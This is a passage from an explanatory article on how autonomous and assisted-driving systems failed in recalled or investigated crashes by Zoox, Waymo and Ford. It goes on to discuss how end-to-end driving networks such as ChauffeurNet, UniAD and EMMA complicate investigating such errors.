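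Zoox did not report a change of label. The shared weakness is that, after losing information, the software let the car move as if the person had gone. Someone who was lying beside a stationary car a moment ago is very likely still there, so the software should have used the last known position to keep the car stopped until the sensors showed that the space was empty. Zoox fixed the problem with a software update that it did not describe. It also said that a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff.

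A month earlier, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi had collided with a car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction". The risk arose when the robotaxi was travelling at more than 40 mph and another car crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane, then stopped. The software could predict with too much confidence that the other car would keep going, and plan a path that left no time to react if it stopped. The perception output may have been correct. Better calibrated confidence would have helped only if the planner had used it, for example by slowing the robotaxi until it was clear what the other car would do.

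### Cases that do not separate so neatly

Waymo's two collisions with one towed pickup truck also began with a wrong prediction. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so part of it stuck out into the next lane. One Waymo car hit the pickup, and a second hit it several minutes later. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states that the software wrongly predicted the pickup's movement, but not whether it had recognised the tow truck and pickup correctly. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation more consistently than human drivers do. Waymo updated the software on all 444 affected vehicles.

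The perception output is clearer in Waymo's collision with a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024. The perception software had given the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the low score could lead to a collision only if three other conditions held: the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, the pole was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. Waymo changed both the software and the map. Either change might have prevented this collision, but Waymo had good reason to make both, since a pole can be missing from the map or misjudged by the perception system.

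On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car correctly detected that a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit might be impassable, but it only slowed down and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) attributes the failure to the software's response alone. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if the risk of flooding was higher. This keeps the cars away from the hazard without changing how the software responds to it. Waymo was still working on a final remedy in May.

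The fault behind Waymo's recall over motorway construction zones cannot be divided between perception and planning. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The remedy addresses both and also makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which is a much better response to an uncertain label than ATG's rule for "other" objects.

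### Driver assistance and stationary cars

The most detailed recent investigation concerns driver assistance, not an ADS, so the driver was responsible for watching the road throughout. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) examines two 2024 crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. Neither car braked, and the two crashes killed three people in total.

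Above 65 mph, the Ford's adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow down for a stationary vehicle, which Ford defined as one that the sensors had never detected moving. The system could still respond to a car that the sensors had detected moving before it stopped, but not to one that was already parked in the lane when they first detected it. Ford told the NTSB that it had chosen this rule because signs, bridges and overpasses can look like stationary vehicles and cause false braking. ATG had given much the same reason for action suppression.

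Automatic emergency braking separately required the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, from the combined camera and radar data. In Philadelphia, the system detected the stationary car only 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of 15 metres and with a confidence of 0. Removing the rules would have made little difference by then, because braking at 9 m/s² for 0.4 seconds reduces a car's speed by only about 8 mph. The larger problem was that the sensors had not detected the car sooner.

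In both cases the NTSB again put the driver's failure to respond first in its statement of probable cause. For San Antonio, it also listed the automation's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor, whereas its statement about Tempe had not mentioned the software.

### Training one network to drive

Engineers could attribute most of these failures to a prediction, a collision type or a priority. This is harder in an end-to-end driving system, where developers train one network, or several connected ones, to turn sensor data into a planned path. Training adjusts every stage to reduce errors in the plan, including the stages that detect objects and predict their movements.

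Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. If the network has several tasks, its developers usually add the losses together:

total loss = *a* × detection loss + *b* × prediction loss + *c* × planning loss

The developers choose the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose a change to the network would lower the detection loss by 0.10 but raise the planning loss by 0.03. If every weight is 1, the total loss falls by 0.07, so training moves the network toward the change. If *c*, the weight on planning, is 5 and the others stay at 1, the total rises by 0.05 and training moves the network away from it. A written rule would state this trade-off between detection and planning explicitly, but here it depends on weights that nobody can see in the finished network.

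Developers make similar choices about training data. If a person crosses away from a crosswalk in one scene out of 10,000, and the network's error in that scene is 100 times its usual error, the scene contributes only about 1% of the total loss. Developers have to decide whether to include more such scenes or give them more weight.

An end-to-end network in the Volvo might have had no "other" class and no history reset, but it could still have made the same mistake. If its input covered only a fraction of a second, it would have had too little history to measure the pedestrian's walking speed. If nobody in its training data had crossed in the middle of a block, it might have predicted that she would wait.

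*ChauffeurNet*, a 2018 paper by Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale at Waymo, describes some of these choices openly. Its network received a top-down picture of the road and the objects detected by a separate perception system, and learned to plan by imitating human drivers. Thirty million examples were not enough, so the researchers added artificial examples in which the car had drifted off course and had to recover, along with losses that penalised collisions and leaving the road. They also hid the car's own past positions in half the training examples, because the network could otherwise learn to continue its previous movement without learning the reasons for it. Discarding history was useful here, and an investigator would have to read the training procedure to discover it.

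### What current systems still show

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), by Hu, Yang, Chen and colleagues, presents UniAD, a research system that trains all its stages together but keeps readable intermediate outputs. These are tracked objects, map elements, predicted paths and a forecast of which parts of the road will be occupied. The stages pass learned lists of numbers to one another, and these contain more information than the readable outputs. A separate optimisation step then moves the planned path away from places the network predicts will be occupied, so at least one designed safety check remains.

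The UniAD paper tests what each intermediate task contributes by removing tasks, and planning worked best when the network learned both to predict paths and to forecast occupied space. These results show which tasks help on average, but they do not identify the cause of a particular error. The paper also shows scenes in which the tracker missed an object or got its direction wrong, but the planned path was still reasonable. This is good for safety but makes investigation harder, because an object's absence from the tracker's output no longer proves that the planner had no information about it.

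Waymo's *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a research model built on Google's Gemini, goes further. It takes camera images, a route instruction and the car's past positions, and outputs the planned path as text. It can also list nearby objects, describe the road layout, and output an explanation of its decision before giving the path. The explanation may help an engineer, but the network can generate a plausible reason that had little effect on the path. The paper acknowledges that EMMA can process only a few image frames and does not use lidar or radar. The frame limit restricts how much of an object's history the network can use, regardless of how the object is classified.

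Investigators can test a network by changing its inputs and observing how its plan changes. Li, Yu, Lan and colleagues did this in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024). When they corrupted the camera images, the plans of some end-to-end models changed little, but a false reading of the car's own speed made the plans much worse. These models had learned to rely mainly on how the car was already moving, which worked well on a dataset of mostly simple driving. An accurate plan was therefore weak evidence that the network had understood the scene.

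The PKL score compares plans made from true objects with plans made from detected ones, and the same comparison can help engineers locate an error inside a system. If the plan is safe only with the true objects, the error came from detection or from how the planner handled the detections. This check is straightforward when the planner receives only a list of objects. In a system like UniAD, engineers would also have to replace the learned numbers that pass between the stages, and it is hard to know their correct values.

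### Fewer interfaces or clearer causes

Joint training could help because many of these failures occurred where one stage passed its output to the next. If Waymo had trained its prediction and planning software together in August 2025, the new predictions would have been less likely to conflict with priorities designed around the old ones. A jointly trained network can also pass on uncertainty that a single label removes, such as when an object is almost equally likely to be a bicycle or a pedestrian.

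On the other hand, Waymo was able to identify the conflicting priorities and correct them within weeks. With one large network, it would have had to add examples, retrain, and check that the new version had not become worse at something else. Engineers already retrain separate perception models this way, but a change to a joint network can affect every part of how the car drives. An investigator may lose even more, because they might be able to conclude only that the network planned badly in an unusual scene.

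Keeping intermediate outputs and an independent braking system is a reasonable compromise, and probably the better choice while these networks remain hard to inspect. But the independent system needs a rule for when to override the network, which brings back the problem of false alarms. In an investigation of unexpected braking, NHTSA found that Cruise cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Cruise's remedy included improving perception, prediction and planning.
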